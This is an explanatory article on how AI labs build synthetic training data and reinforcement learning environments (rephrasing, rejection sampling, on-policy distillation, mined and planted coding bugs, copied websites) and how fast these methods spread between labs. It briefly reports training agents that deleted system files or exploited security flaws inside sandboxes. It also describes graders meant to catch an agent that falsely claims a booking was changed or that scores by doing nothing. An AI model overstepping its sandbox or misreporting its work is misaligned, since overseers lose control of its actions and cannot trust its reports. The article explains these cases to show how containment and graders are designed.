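# Synthetic Training Data and Reinforcement Learning Environments: How They Are Made and How Fast the Techniques Spread Between AI Labs

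## What labs manufacture to train models, and what it means for a technique to spread

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Developers train it by feeding it examples and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Until recently, nearly all of those examples were web pages, books and computer code written by people. AI labs, the companies and institutes that build these models, now make much of the training material themselves. Some of it is synthetic data, which a model or program has written or transformed. The rest is automatically graded practice tasks, which run in software called reinforcement learning environments.

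Labs publish some of their methods for making synthetic training data and reinforcement learning environments, and keep others secret. How fast these methods spread affects how long any one lab can stay ahead.

### The stages of training

Labs train a model in stages. The stages are easiest to see in Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage along with the finished model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-training on 100 billion, then training on a further 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. Post-training then begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers, and continues with preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. It ends with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts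 tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

Pre-training gives a model its general knowledge and command of language, and it still runs mostly on collected text. Olmo 3's pre-training mix came from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other natural sources. The Chinese lab DeepSeek filters out the output of weaker models and poor machine translations because, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), they mostly reword information already in the corpus. It is also preparing to use synthetic data on a large scale in later models. The chip maker NVIDIA generated text for languages in which natural text is scarce. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes using models to translate English documents into 22 Indian languages, which yielded about 2.83 trillion tokens. Very little of that went into the model. An extra 100-billion-token round of pre-training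 set aside 10 billion tokens for Indian-language text, synthetic and natural together. Scores on five Indian-language benchmarks rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, though NVIDIA did not separate the effects of the synthetic and natural text.

Mid-training is a newer and looser term. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found no standard definition and defines mid-training as any phase between pre-training and post-training, typically with more specialised data than pre-training and more data than post-training.

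Manufactured material can make up most of the mid-training mix. In the published list of Olmo 3's mid-training sources, those labeled synthetic add up to about 57.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens. They include rewritten mathematics pages, generated Python code, question-and-answer sets drawn from Reddit and Wikipedia, and worked reasoning from other models. NVIDIA's mid-training for coding agents (models that act through tools over many steps) used 65.4 billion tokens and mixed software repositories and their histories with records of agents at work. NVIDIA then gave the same fine-tuning to versions of its model with and without this stage. When run in OpenAI's Codex software, the version with it solved 61.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 48.4% for the version without it. NVIDIA ran this test itself, and the result covers the whole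 mixture, so it doesn't show how much the agent records contributed.

In post-training, Olmo 3's SFT data includes synthetic examples with long passages of reasoning. RL relies most on manufactured material, since every attempt needs a task and a way to score it. NVIDIA reports 21 environments and 37 RL datasets in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports about 120,000 environments for a coding agent. DeepSeek adds a final round of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or scores of another. Its model writes answers and learns to match the word-by-word probabilities of more than 40 specialised "teacher" models.

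### One task from start to finish

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. Their first example of an environment is a code repository with a failing test suite. Such a repository might hold a calendar library with a bug that makes it reject 29 February in leap years.

The environment is the software the model acts in. Here it includes a copy of the repository at the version that contains the bug, an operating system, and tools for reading, editing and running code. It often comes as a container, an isolated package of software that starts in the same state every time.

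The task consists of an instruction and a grader. The instruction might be "make the library accept valid leap days". The grader is whatever scores the result, here a program that runs the repository's tests. Some of these tests fail before the repair and should pass after it ("fail-to-pass"). Others already pass before the repair and should still pass after it ("pass-to-pass"), which catches a repair that breaks something else.

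A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the scaffold, has to carry out its commands and return the results. The model might run the tests, read the error, open the file with the leap-year rule, change a line, run the tests again and stop. The record of that attempt, including the model's reasoning, commands and results, is called a trajectory. The grader scores the trajectory, for example 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.

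One score gives the training software nothing to compare, so labs run the same task many times. Say that eight attempts produce three successes. A widely used algorithm called GRPO compares each attempt with its group. In the simplest version, attempt *i* with score *r*ᵢ gets the value

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (average score of the group)

The average here is 3/8, or 0.375, so each success gets +0.625 and each failure −0.375. The software then changes the weights to make the steps in successful trajectories more probable and those in failed ones less probable. Nobody has to mark which edit fixed the bug. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every *A*ᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. People who build tasks therefore care a great deal about the pass rate, the share of attempts that the grader accepts.

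Labs can also save the three successful trajectories as examples for mid-training or SFT, as Barber and Denain's interviewees described, so an environment built for RL can produce synthetic data too.

Sources define these words differently. DeepSeek treats the environment as part of a task. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a researcher's overview of the field, treats the task and the scaffold as parts of the environment. The number of tasks per environment also varies. A coding environment often holds a single task, while a copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds. These differences make the labs' environment counts hard to compare. NVIDIA's 21 environments are broad kinds of work such as conversational tool use, while Xiaomi's 120,000 presumably include a separate one for each coding problem.

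### Why collected text stopped being enough

The supply of good text is finite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate of roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, with training sets already approaching that size. The estimate depends on how one defines quality. DeepSeek trained its latest model on 45 trillion tokens, only an eighth of them from its multimodal data. Still, nobody expects the supply of human writing to grow as fast as labs' demand for it.

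RL also needs tasks a program can score, which a larger web would not have provided. A forum thread about a leap-year bug may contain the right answer, but it has no grader. It also records only one sequence of actions, so it can't show an agent what a different command would have done. Benchmarks have graders, but *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* puts the typical agent benchmark at a few dozen to a few hundred handwritten tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

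Software repositories offered a solution, because many already contain tests. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* gives fixing a repository issue as its example of a task for which labs can generate and check data automatically. A lab can run the existing tests and have a model write new ones for the issue, which is usually easier than writing the fix. The essay describes this way of generating and checking data as the cornerstone of mid-training and post-training, and notes that it is now moving into pre-training too.

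DeepSeek makes the strongest claim for the value of such work. It kept its post-training algorithms essentially unchanged for V4.1-Flash and credits "essentially all of the observed gains" to better data and environments. This is one lab's account of one model, but it carries some weight because DeepSeek is known partly for algorithms such as GRPO.

### Four things that can pass between labs

People may mean several things when they say a technique has spread, and how long it takes to spread depends on which one they mean.

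The idea that something works spreads most easily, for instance that RL on problems with checkable answers produces a model that reasons at length. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likens the effect to the four-minute mile, because after one lab succeeds, others know that the effort is worth funding. They can learn of the success through gossip, from researchers who change jobs, or sometimes from a public announcement alone.

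A written recipe gives the steps of a technique. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI published an early one in *Kimi K2* (2025), which describes a large-scale pipeline for synthesising agent data, followed by RL in real and synthetic environments. DeepSeek's September 2026 report describes which automated agents build a coding task, which attempt it, and which inspect and repair it.

Labs can also share the finished material, meaning the tasks, graders and data themselves. NVIDIA placed most of the RL environments for Nemotron 3 Super in an open library, where other labs can use them without building anything. The recipe and the material don't always spread together. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use SwallowMath, a public collection of mathematics pages that a Llama model had rewritten, but its licence carried restrictions. They made their own version by running the published prompt over the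 same source pages with a different model. In short test runs, the original raised scores on the MATH benchmark by 16.0 points and the remake by 18.5, though the remake was also larger. This suggests that a prompt and some computing power can be enough to reproduce a collection of rewritten text.

The ability to run production at scale is much harder to transfer. DeepSeek describes simultaneously running millions of sandboxes, the isolated computers in which a model's actions run during training. To reach that scale, it wrote its own system for assigning sandboxes to machines and raised each machine's capacity from roughly 1,000 sandboxes to more than 2,500. It also had to contain agents that deleted system files or exploited newly disclosed security flaws. People are also a constraint. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control during rapid growth as the main bottleneck, and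 one supplier's founder said that trailing labs tend to favour SFT because large RL pipelines are so hard to get working.

Each of these can have its own lag, the time between one lab's first use of a technique and another's. A lab might hear an idea in a week, read the recipe six months later and need another year to produce good tasks in volume. Epoch AI points out that even if a lab understood a rival's innovation on the day of release, it would still need a new training run, which might take three months.

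### Two positions on how long a lead lasts

One view is that a mature pipeline gives a lab a lasting lead. Patel and AJ (2025) write "Data is a Moat" in the subtitle of *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, their report for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. The argument is roughly that if the gains come from tasks and environments that a lab keeps private, rivals can't reconstruct them from a paper. The advantage may also be self-reinforcing, since labs turn their models' failures in real use into new tasks, and a lab with more users sees more failures.

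The opposing view is that rivals copy whatever matters within months. Its best-known example is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, several labs followed with their own within months, some using several times less computing power. On this view, a pipeline gives a lab a head start that the lab has to keep renewing. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as copying, because a rival can match a model's scores without having the pipeline behind it.

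### What outsiders can observe

Most of the detailed evidence comes from labs' own reports, which are first-hand but include only what the lab chooses to disclose. Fully open projects are the exception. For example, anyone can count the synthetic tokens in Olmo 3. Open-weight models let anyone download their trained parameters, but Ettinger and colleagues note that the ones used in most open RL research come without their pre-training or mid-training data. A researcher who measures a gain from RL on such a model therefore can't rule out that the test questions were in the earlier data.

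Outsiders can also run the same benchmarks on each released model and record when a capability first appears. This shows when a result was reached but gives little information about the method. The main sources on methods inside companies are interviews and analysts' estimates. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine in conversation and nine in writing, and mostly quoted them without names. Their findings are therefore informed testimony about common practice and can't be checked lab by lab.

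Closed labs, which release neither weights nor training data, are the hardest to observe. They build environments in-house partly for secrecy. Their suppliers often can't see what happens after a sale. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers used the environments for RL or to generate example trajectories. Even insiders may know only part of the process. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, Raffel (2025) thinks that for many frontier models, semi-isolated teams each handle their own part of the work.

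Announcement dates don't show exactly how long a technique took to spread. Epoch AI reports a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Neither completion date is public. The time between two labs' announcements can understate the true lag, because it leaves out the time the first lab had the technique before announcing it, or overstate it, because it includes the time the second lab had the technique working before releasing anything.

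## How synthetic text and demonstrations are generated

A generator is a model that writes training material. If a lab only prompted its generator repeatedly, it would mostly get back what the model had already learned. The methods that work therefore add something from outside the model, usually a human-written document or a check that filters out bad output.

### Rewriting documents for pre-training

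A model that sees a factual page once in pre-training learns only some of the facts. Repeating the page ten times helps less with each pass and makes the model more likely to memorise the wording. A generator can instead rephrase the page, so that the model trains on the same facts in different words.

Moonshot's version, described in *Kimi K2*, starts from high-quality documents that are rich in facts. Software cuts each document into segments, and a generator rewrites them in order with the context in view, because a model tends to lose parts of a long document when it rewrites the whole thing at once. Moonshot prompts the generator to use a range of styles and points of view. After the software rejoins the segments, Moonshot checks the meaning of each rewritten passage against its source before using the text in pre-training. For mathematics pages, Moonshot uses a different prompt that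 turns them into study notes, an idea it took from SwallowMath, the same public collection that Ettinger and colleagues remade for Olmo 3.

Moonshot tested rephrasing on an early version of K2 with SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Training on ten passes over the original text gave 23.76% accuracy. Ten passes over one rewrite gave 27.39%, and one pass over each of ten different rewrites gave 28.94%. Most of the gain came with the first rewrite, which suggests that clearer wording helped as well as variety. This is one lab's test of one model, on a benchmark that suits rephrasing because it measures recall of facts. Moonshot was cautious about extending the method and rephrased each of its other large collections at most twice.

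### How much synthetic text to mix in

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), working mostly at Meta, tested the question on a much larger scale in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters (weights) on up to 200 billion tokens. Some of the synthetic text was web pages that a generator had rewritten, either in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. The rest was "textbook" chapters that the generator wrote from outlines, without a source document. They judged each model by its validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

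Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text, but a mix of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%, though the team's finer search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. Textbook chapters did worse than rewritten pages. Training on them alone gave clearly higher loss, and a mix with 33% textbooks overtook pure web text only after about 20 billion tokens.

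The web text in these tests was unfiltered. Labs filter theirs heavily, so the speed-up over a lab's real pre-training data is probably smaller.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), mostly at the AI company Hugging Face, used filtered pages in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* and reached a different conclusion about the ratio. They used generators to turn web pages into four teaching formats, trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. The model trained on the best collection of ordinary web text scored 13.77.

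| Format of the rewritten text | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Question lists (FAQs) | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mixing synthetic and non-synthetic text worked best for every format, as in the Meta study. But when Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, scores were highest at shares between 60% and 80%, at least double what Kang and colleagues recommend.

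The most likely explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict ordinary prose, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, which consist largely of questions. A page rewritten as a list of questions closely resembles a benchmark. The table format raised scores on SQuAD v2, a reading test, by 18.72 points over the web baseline, but lowered them on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the test. There may be no single best ratio for a lab to discover and keep secret.

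Both studies found that the generator doesn't need to be large. In the Meta tests, an 8-billion-parameter generator beat a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one. Niklaus and colleagues found that about 1 billion parameters was enough for most prompts. They used a small generator to make 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). An earlier collection of 400 billion tokens, made with a 70-billion-parameter model, took roughly 352,000 GPU-hours. So a lab can make this kind of data without owning a frontier model. The prompts and the finished collection are public.

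Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested how far rewriting can stretch a fixed supply of text in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They trained a small model on only 200 million tokens of real text, with as much computing power as it could use. Adding 32 rewrites of every document lowered the model's loss on real web text from 3.55 to 3.41, by which point the gains had flattened. They estimate that a model without the rewrites would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to do as well. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of each document, to make one very long document, raised that figure to 1.80. Some of the improvement may come from the generator, Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, though the team gives reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation.

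### Keeping only the answers that pass

Some bad text is tolerable in pre-training, but it does more harm in SFT because the model learns to imitate each example closely. Labs therefore use rejection sampling. They have a model write several answers to each question in a set, check every answer, and keep only the ones that pass. For example, a lab could save the three successful leap-year repairs for SFT.

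The check can be a known answer, a program or a judging model. Moonshot used specialised in-house models to write candidate answers for K2's fine-tuning, then had other models or people judge them. For its next model, it also collected successful attempts from RL on visual tasks. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes fine-tuning on these attempts so that later rounds of RL start from better reasoning.

When a model has invented the question too, there is no known answer to check against. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model under these conditions in *Synthetic Data RL*. The only human input was a definition of the task, giving its subject and the format of questions and answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out keywords, which a search program used to fetch relevant passages from a library such as Wikipedia. GPT-4o then wrote 500 questions based on the passages and answered each one several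 times. The most frequent answer was treated as correct.

Next the team fitted the questions to the student, a model called Qwen2.5-7B. The student tried each question once. The instructor wrote harder versions of the questions it got right and easier versions of those it got wrong. The student then tried every question in the enlarged set many times, and the team ranked the questions by pass rate:

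score = (correct attempts) / (all attempts), or 1 if no attempt was correct

They kept the 500 questions with the lowest scores, which the student solved occasionally. The second half of the rule ranks questions the student never solved last, because they may be too hard or have wrong official answers, and either way would teach the student nothing useful. The student then trained on the 500 questions with GRPO, an RL algorithm. The surviving answers were used to grade the student's attempts, not as examples to imitate.

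On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the student's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 91.7%. RL on 500 human-written questions gave 91.2%, and RL on all 7,473 gave 92.1%. Leaving out the step that made questions harder and easier cut accuracy to 89.1%. With a 7-billion-parameter model instead of GPT-4o as the instructor, the student still reached 89.8%.

Human questions had a larger advantage over synthetic ones outside mathematics. On LogiQA, a test of logical reading, the full human set gave 58.1% and the synthetic questions 53.4%. On MedNLI, which tests inference from clinical notes, 500 human questions gave 88.0% and the synthetic ones 85.1%. The method failed completely with one student model, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. Human questions failed with it too, so the problem was the student model. Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's lack of behaviors such as checking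 its work and backtracking. Their result therefore depends partly on using Qwen, whose earlier training had already given it the behaviors that RL then strengthened.

### Demonstrations of tool use

Few people write down, step by step, how they used a booking system or a database, so there is little for a lab to collect or rewrite. Moonshot built the missing demonstrations almost from nothing. The process in *Kimi K2* runs as follows:

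1. Moonshot gathered descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub. It then had a model invent over 20,000 more, starting from broad fields such as financial trading or robot control and working down to particular applications.
2. It created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools.
3. For each agent a model wrote tasks, from simple to complex, each with a rubric. The rubric states what counts as success, which tools the agent should probably use, and what to check along the way.
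4. The agent worked through each task in conversation with a simulated user, a model playing a person with a particular manner and preferences. A further model played the tools. It kept track of what each action had changed and sometimes returned a failure or a partial result.
5. A judging model compared each trajectory with the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones for SFT.

Suppose the task is to move a customer's flight. The simulated customer might forget to give the booking number, and the simulated airline system might report that the new flight is full. An agent that asks for the number and offers another flight produces a trajectory worth imitating. Selecting such trajectories is rejection sampling again, applied to a whole conversation and its actions instead of a single answer.

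The process can produce tens of thousands of examples without access to a real booking system. But because nearly every part is a model, a simulated airline may accept a request that a real one would refuse, and the judge may not detect the error. Moonshot acknowledges the limits of simulation and used real sandboxes and tests for coding. It credits the demonstrations with "significant improvements" in tool use but gives no figure, so it is hard to tell how much the simulated part contributed.

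### On-policy distillation

In all the methods so far, the student learns from finished text or from one score per attempt. On-policy distillation gives the student a score for every token. "On-policy" means the student trains on its own attempts.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from a US AI company, explains the procedure. The student writes an attempt at a task. A stronger model, the teacher, reads the attempt and works out how probable it would have found each token at that point. It writes nothing itself. If *S* and *T* are the probabilities that student and teacher give to a token *y*ₜ after the same preceding text, the token's reward is

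*A*ₜ = log *T*(*y*ₜ) − log *S*(*y*ₜ)

Say that the student gave a word a probability of 50%. If the teacher gives it 80%, the reward is about +0.47, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is about −2.3. Over many attempts the training minimises

*D*(*S* ‖ *T*) = average, over text the student wrote, of [log *S*(*y*ₜ) − log *T*(*y*ₜ)]

Mathematicians call this quantity the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when student and teacher give identical probabilities.

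Imitating a teacher's finished answers uses a similar formula, but averages over text that the teacher wrote. A good teacher rarely makes an early mistake in a long calculation, so its answers contain few examples of recovering from one. A student trained only on such answers can make a small mistake, reach a situation that never came up in training, and make further mistakes. On-policy distillation instead trains the student in the situations it gets into.

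In one of the article's examples, a small student model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalise the phrases where the student starts to go wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the preceding text. Ordinary RL would have given the whole attempt a single bad score.

On-policy distillation can take much less computing than RL or imitation. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from Alibaba's Qwen3 report for a model that had already learned from a teacher's answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. In its own partial replication, Thinking Machines Lab raised a similar model's score from 60% to 70% and estimated that reaching 70% by imitation alone would have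 taken 9 to 30 times as much computing. That estimate is rough because it extrapolates the imitation results to about 2 million examples.

According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student. A higher benchmark score isn't enough to make a model a suitable teacher. The student also has to be able to produce roughly the right tokens already, because the teacher can only score what the student writes. This is one reason labs usually run a round of SFT first.

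DeepSeek's final round of distillation works this way, and combines specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding into one model. The objective in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is a weighted sum over the teachers *T*ᵢ:

*L* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *D*(*S* ‖ *T*ᵢ)

V4 had more than ten teachers. DeepSeek also compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at each step, where most earlier work looked only at the token the student chose. It found the single-token version noisy and often unstable. With a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, storing every teacher's full probabilities would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves a compact internal result from each teacher and recomputes the probabilities from it when needed. The formula fits on one line and is easy to copy, but running it with as many teachers as V4.1-Flash had takes a good deal of engineering.

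Fu, Huang and colleagues list public reports on Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 that describe on-policy distillation or something close to it.

### Inherited errors and lost variety

A generator's mistakes can pass into models trained on its output. *Kimi K2* lists factual errors and invented statements among the unsolved problems of rephrasing at scale. The usual filters catch only some of these mistakes. Comparing a rewritten page with its source won't reveal an error in the source. A majority vote removes random slips, but it selects the wrong answer if the generator makes the same mistake most of the time. In on-policy distillation, the student moves towards its teacher's behaviour, including its flaws.

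Uniformity in synthetic text may do more damage than errors, at least in pre-training. Niklaus and colleagues compared mathematics problems written by two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. In a sample of 1,000, every Qwen 3 output had both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet the model trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with the same word. They call this "template collapse" and think that a model soon has nothing left to learn from such uniform text.

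Guo and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-4o. When they gave it one sample question about the degree of a polynomial, it wrote more questions on that topic. They got more variety by first asking it to describe the general kind of problem, then asking it to write new questions from both the description and the sample.

On-policy distillation can reduce the variety of a model's outputs because of the loss it uses. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that the reverse divergence penalises a student for writing things its teacher would not, but not for no longer writing things the teacher would. If the teacher can prove a theorem in two good ways, the student can lose one of them without being penalised.

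### Model collapse

If each model trains on text from the one before, losses of variety can add up. A phrase that the first model rarely writes may not appear in the text that the second model learns from, and the third then cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues formalised this as "model collapse" in 2023. According to Kang and colleagues, 2024 work by Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a single round of synthetic training could do harm, and that a small model trained on children's stories could collapse when as little as 1% of its data was synthetic. Many people took such results to mean that synthetic data was a dead end.

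Later tests with real text in the mix don't support that reading. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rewritten pages at any scale they tried, and their fitted curves predict that every mixture of synthetic and web text would eventually reach a lower loss than web text alone. Training on the textbook chapters did produce the pattern the collapse papers predicted, especially with little data, plausibly because a rewritten page keeps the content of a human document while the generator supplies most of a textbook chapter's content.

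Kim and colleagues found that extra rewrites kept lowering the loss on real web text as long as they tuned the share of real text and how many times they repeated it in training. They would not expect such steady gains from pooling all the text together. Rewriting also seems to lose something that real text provides. When Niklaus and colleagues left out real text, performance suffered mainly on tests of everyday language.

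All three studies cover a single round of training, and their largest runs used less than a hundredth of the tokens that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. So they can't rule out harm that builds up slowly over several generations of models or over much longer training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites possible harm over long training as a further reason for its filter against reworded text.

Post-training already runs in loops. Moonshot, for example, feeds successful RL attempts back into fine-tuning. Unlike in the collapse experiments, a grader rejects the failures in every round, which adds information the model didn't have. This keeps errors from accumulating only to the extent that the grader is right. It does less to preserve variety, because a grader that accepts any correct answer will accept the same one each time the model repeats it.

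## How reinforcement learning tasks and environments are built

Labs and researchers create reinforcement learning tasks by taking them from the history of software projects, planting bugs in working code, building copies of websites and office programs, and having models construct entire environments. How many tasks they can make depends largely on how much existing human work each one needs.

### Mining code history

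Much of the world's open-source software is on GitHub, which keeps the past versions of each project. A report of a fault, such as a calendar library rejecting 29 February, is called an issue. A developer who fixes the fault submits the proposed changes as a pull request, and a careful developer includes new tests. These records give a task builder nearly everything needed to make a task. The issue becomes the instruction, the version just before the fix becomes the starting point, and the tests become the grader. The developer's fix, often called the gold patch, stays hidden from the model.

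To check the task, the builder runs the tests once without the gold patch and once with it, to see which are fail-to-pass and which are pass-to-pass. There must be at least one fail-to-pass test, or a model could get full marks by doing nothing. For the calendar library, a fail-to-pass test might check that 29 February 2024 is valid, while an older pass-to-pass test checks that 29 February 2023 is not. A model that made the library accept every 29 February would pass the first test and fail the second.

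Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), at the cloud company Nebius, applied this method on a large scale in *SWE-rebench*. They started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues in Python projects. They then used simple rules to narrow these to roughly 153,400 candidates, for example by removing pull requests that were never merged or that changed no tests.

The next step was to get old software to run. A version from several years ago may depend on libraries that have since changed, and its installation notes may be incomplete or wrong. The team had a language model read each project's files and write installation instructions, then revise them when they failed. This produced a working installation for at least one task in 31% of the projects. After the team ran the tests, 21,336 tasks were left, about 5% of the original pull requests and about one in seven of the candidates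 that had looked suitable.

DeepSeek did the same with a larger starting pool. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes collecting millions of pairs of issues and pull requests, then using rules and model judgements to keep only pairs with a reasonable description, a related repair and tests. An agent running on DeepSeek's own model then installed the software and ran the tests. It reported the results in a standard format so that one grading program could read them for Python, Java, Go, PHP and several other languages. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the gold patch made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed. Its RL training used 24,667 coding tasks. If "millions" means at least two million, the yield was about 1% or lower.

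Mined tasks have the advantage of being based on repairs that someone needed. But their number depends on developers' habits, and a project without tests yields none. The repairs are also public, so a model may have been trained on some of them during pre-training.

### Planting bugs

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the procedure in *SWE-smith* by installing the current, working version of a project and then breaking it. An agent did most of the installing and a person checked the result. One installation could then serve hundreds of tasks, whereas mining may need a new one for each historical version.

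The researchers created bugs in four ways. In the first, a language model either inserted a subtle mistake into a function or rewrote the function from its description alone, introducing mistakes by accident. In the second, an ordinary program altered the code mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition or swapping a plus for a minus. The third combined several existing bugs from the same part of a project, so that one repair would not be enough. In the fourth, a model took a real pull request and undid its changes in the current code, which brought back an old bug without requiring the old version of the software.

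Because breaking code doesn't always break a test, the team ran the project's tests after each change and kept the bug only if at least one previously passing test failed. Those tests became the fail-to-pass tests, and the original code the gold patch. A model then wrote an issue report from the bug, a failing test and the error output.

| How the bug was made | Share that broke at least one test | Tasks kept |
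| --- | --- | --- |
| Model inserts a mistake | 56.0% | 17,887 |
| Model rewrites a function | 35.0% | 4,173 |
| Program alters the code | 40.2% | 15,641 |
| Several bugs combined | 96.9% | 10,092 |
| Model undoes a pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 |

SWE-smith produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects, and about half of the attempted bugs passed the check. That is ten times the yield of SWE-rebench, though the comparison favors SWE-smith because its count included only projects that were already running. Combined bugs also passed often, partly because they were made from bugs that had already passed the check.

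To test the tasks, the team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 successful trajectories from a stronger model. The fine-tuned model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a good result for an open model of that size in early 2025. Training on planted bugs can therefore improve a model's ability to fix real ones, at least when it learns by imitating successful solutions. It may help less with larger changes, because a deleted condition usually takes only a line or two to repair, while many real pull requests add a new feature.

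### Copying websites and office software

Most office work comes without tests. Labs also can't send thousands of half-trained agents to a real airline's website, because the agents would make real bookings and nobody could reset the site between attempts. Builders therefore make working copies of websites and software. Barber and Denain's examples include copies of Airbnb, the Bloomberg financial terminal and Excel. A task in the Airbnb copy might be to find the cheapest listing that meets certain conditions, and a task in the Excel copy might be to make a pivot table from raw data.

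The copy needs a state, meaning all the data the application holds at a given moment. For a booking site, this includes rooms, prices, customers, existing bookings and who has permission to change them. The builder fills a database with plausible records and saves a snapshot so that every attempt can start from the same point. RL depends on this because if the last free room was already booked at the start of one attempt but not another, the difference between their scores would be a poor measure of which actions were better.

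The agent reads and changes the state through tools, which can be a browser where it clicks and types, or a set of functions such as "search listings" and "cancel booking". Functions are easier to build because they don't need web pages, but an agent trained only on functions gets no practice at finding a button. Either way, the software behind the tools has to enforce the application's rules. For example, it should reject a double booking and leave the database unchanged.

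Graders can inspect the state of the environment after the agent finishes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer service for an airline and a shop, uses this approach. Its grader compares the database at the end of a conversation with the database that the right actions would have produced. An agent that tells the customer "your flight is changed" without changing it therefore fails. When a task includes a question, the grader must also check the agent's answer.

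Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of check in *WebArena*, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system. They wrote 241 task templates with blanks for details such as a product or a date, which they filled in to make 812 tasks. The same method works for training, where one copy of a site can supply many tasks once someone has built its state and tools.

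RL strengthens whatever succeeds in training, so a poor copy of a website can teach an agent habits that fail on the real site. If a copy of Airbnb has only 12 listings, all on one page, the agent can read every price and never learn to use the filters, which it would need on a site with thousands of listings. If every click works the first time, the agent has no reason to check that a booking went through. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a practitioner's overview, argues that agents trained only in clean, deterministic environments (where the same action always has the same result) fail in real use. The overview offers no experimental evidence for this, but the mechanism is plausible.

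Rising scores in the copy can't reveal the problem, so *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* distinguishes a model's score on tasks like those it trained on from its score on a benchmark that people built independently. It warns that the two can diverge sharply.

Office tasks also need believable documents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes generating tasks in knowledge work and file handling from 1.3 million PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files found in the code repositories the team had collected. These files presumably include some of the odd layouts and half-finished tables that a model would leave out if asked to invent a spreadsheet.

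### Environments that a model builds

For its V3.2 model, DeepSeek also had an agent build environments for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. The agent received a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It gathered data on cities, hotels and restaurants from the internet and stored it in a database. It then wrote functions for looking up that data, which became the environment's tools.

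Next the agent wrote a simple task and two programs, one to solve the task and one to check the solution. The solving program could call the tools and perform calculations but could not read the database directly, so if it succeeded, a model with the same tools could in principle succeed too. When the solution failed the check, the agent revised one program or the other until it passed. The agent then made the task harder step by step, updating both programs each time and adding tools when the existing ones were no longer enough.

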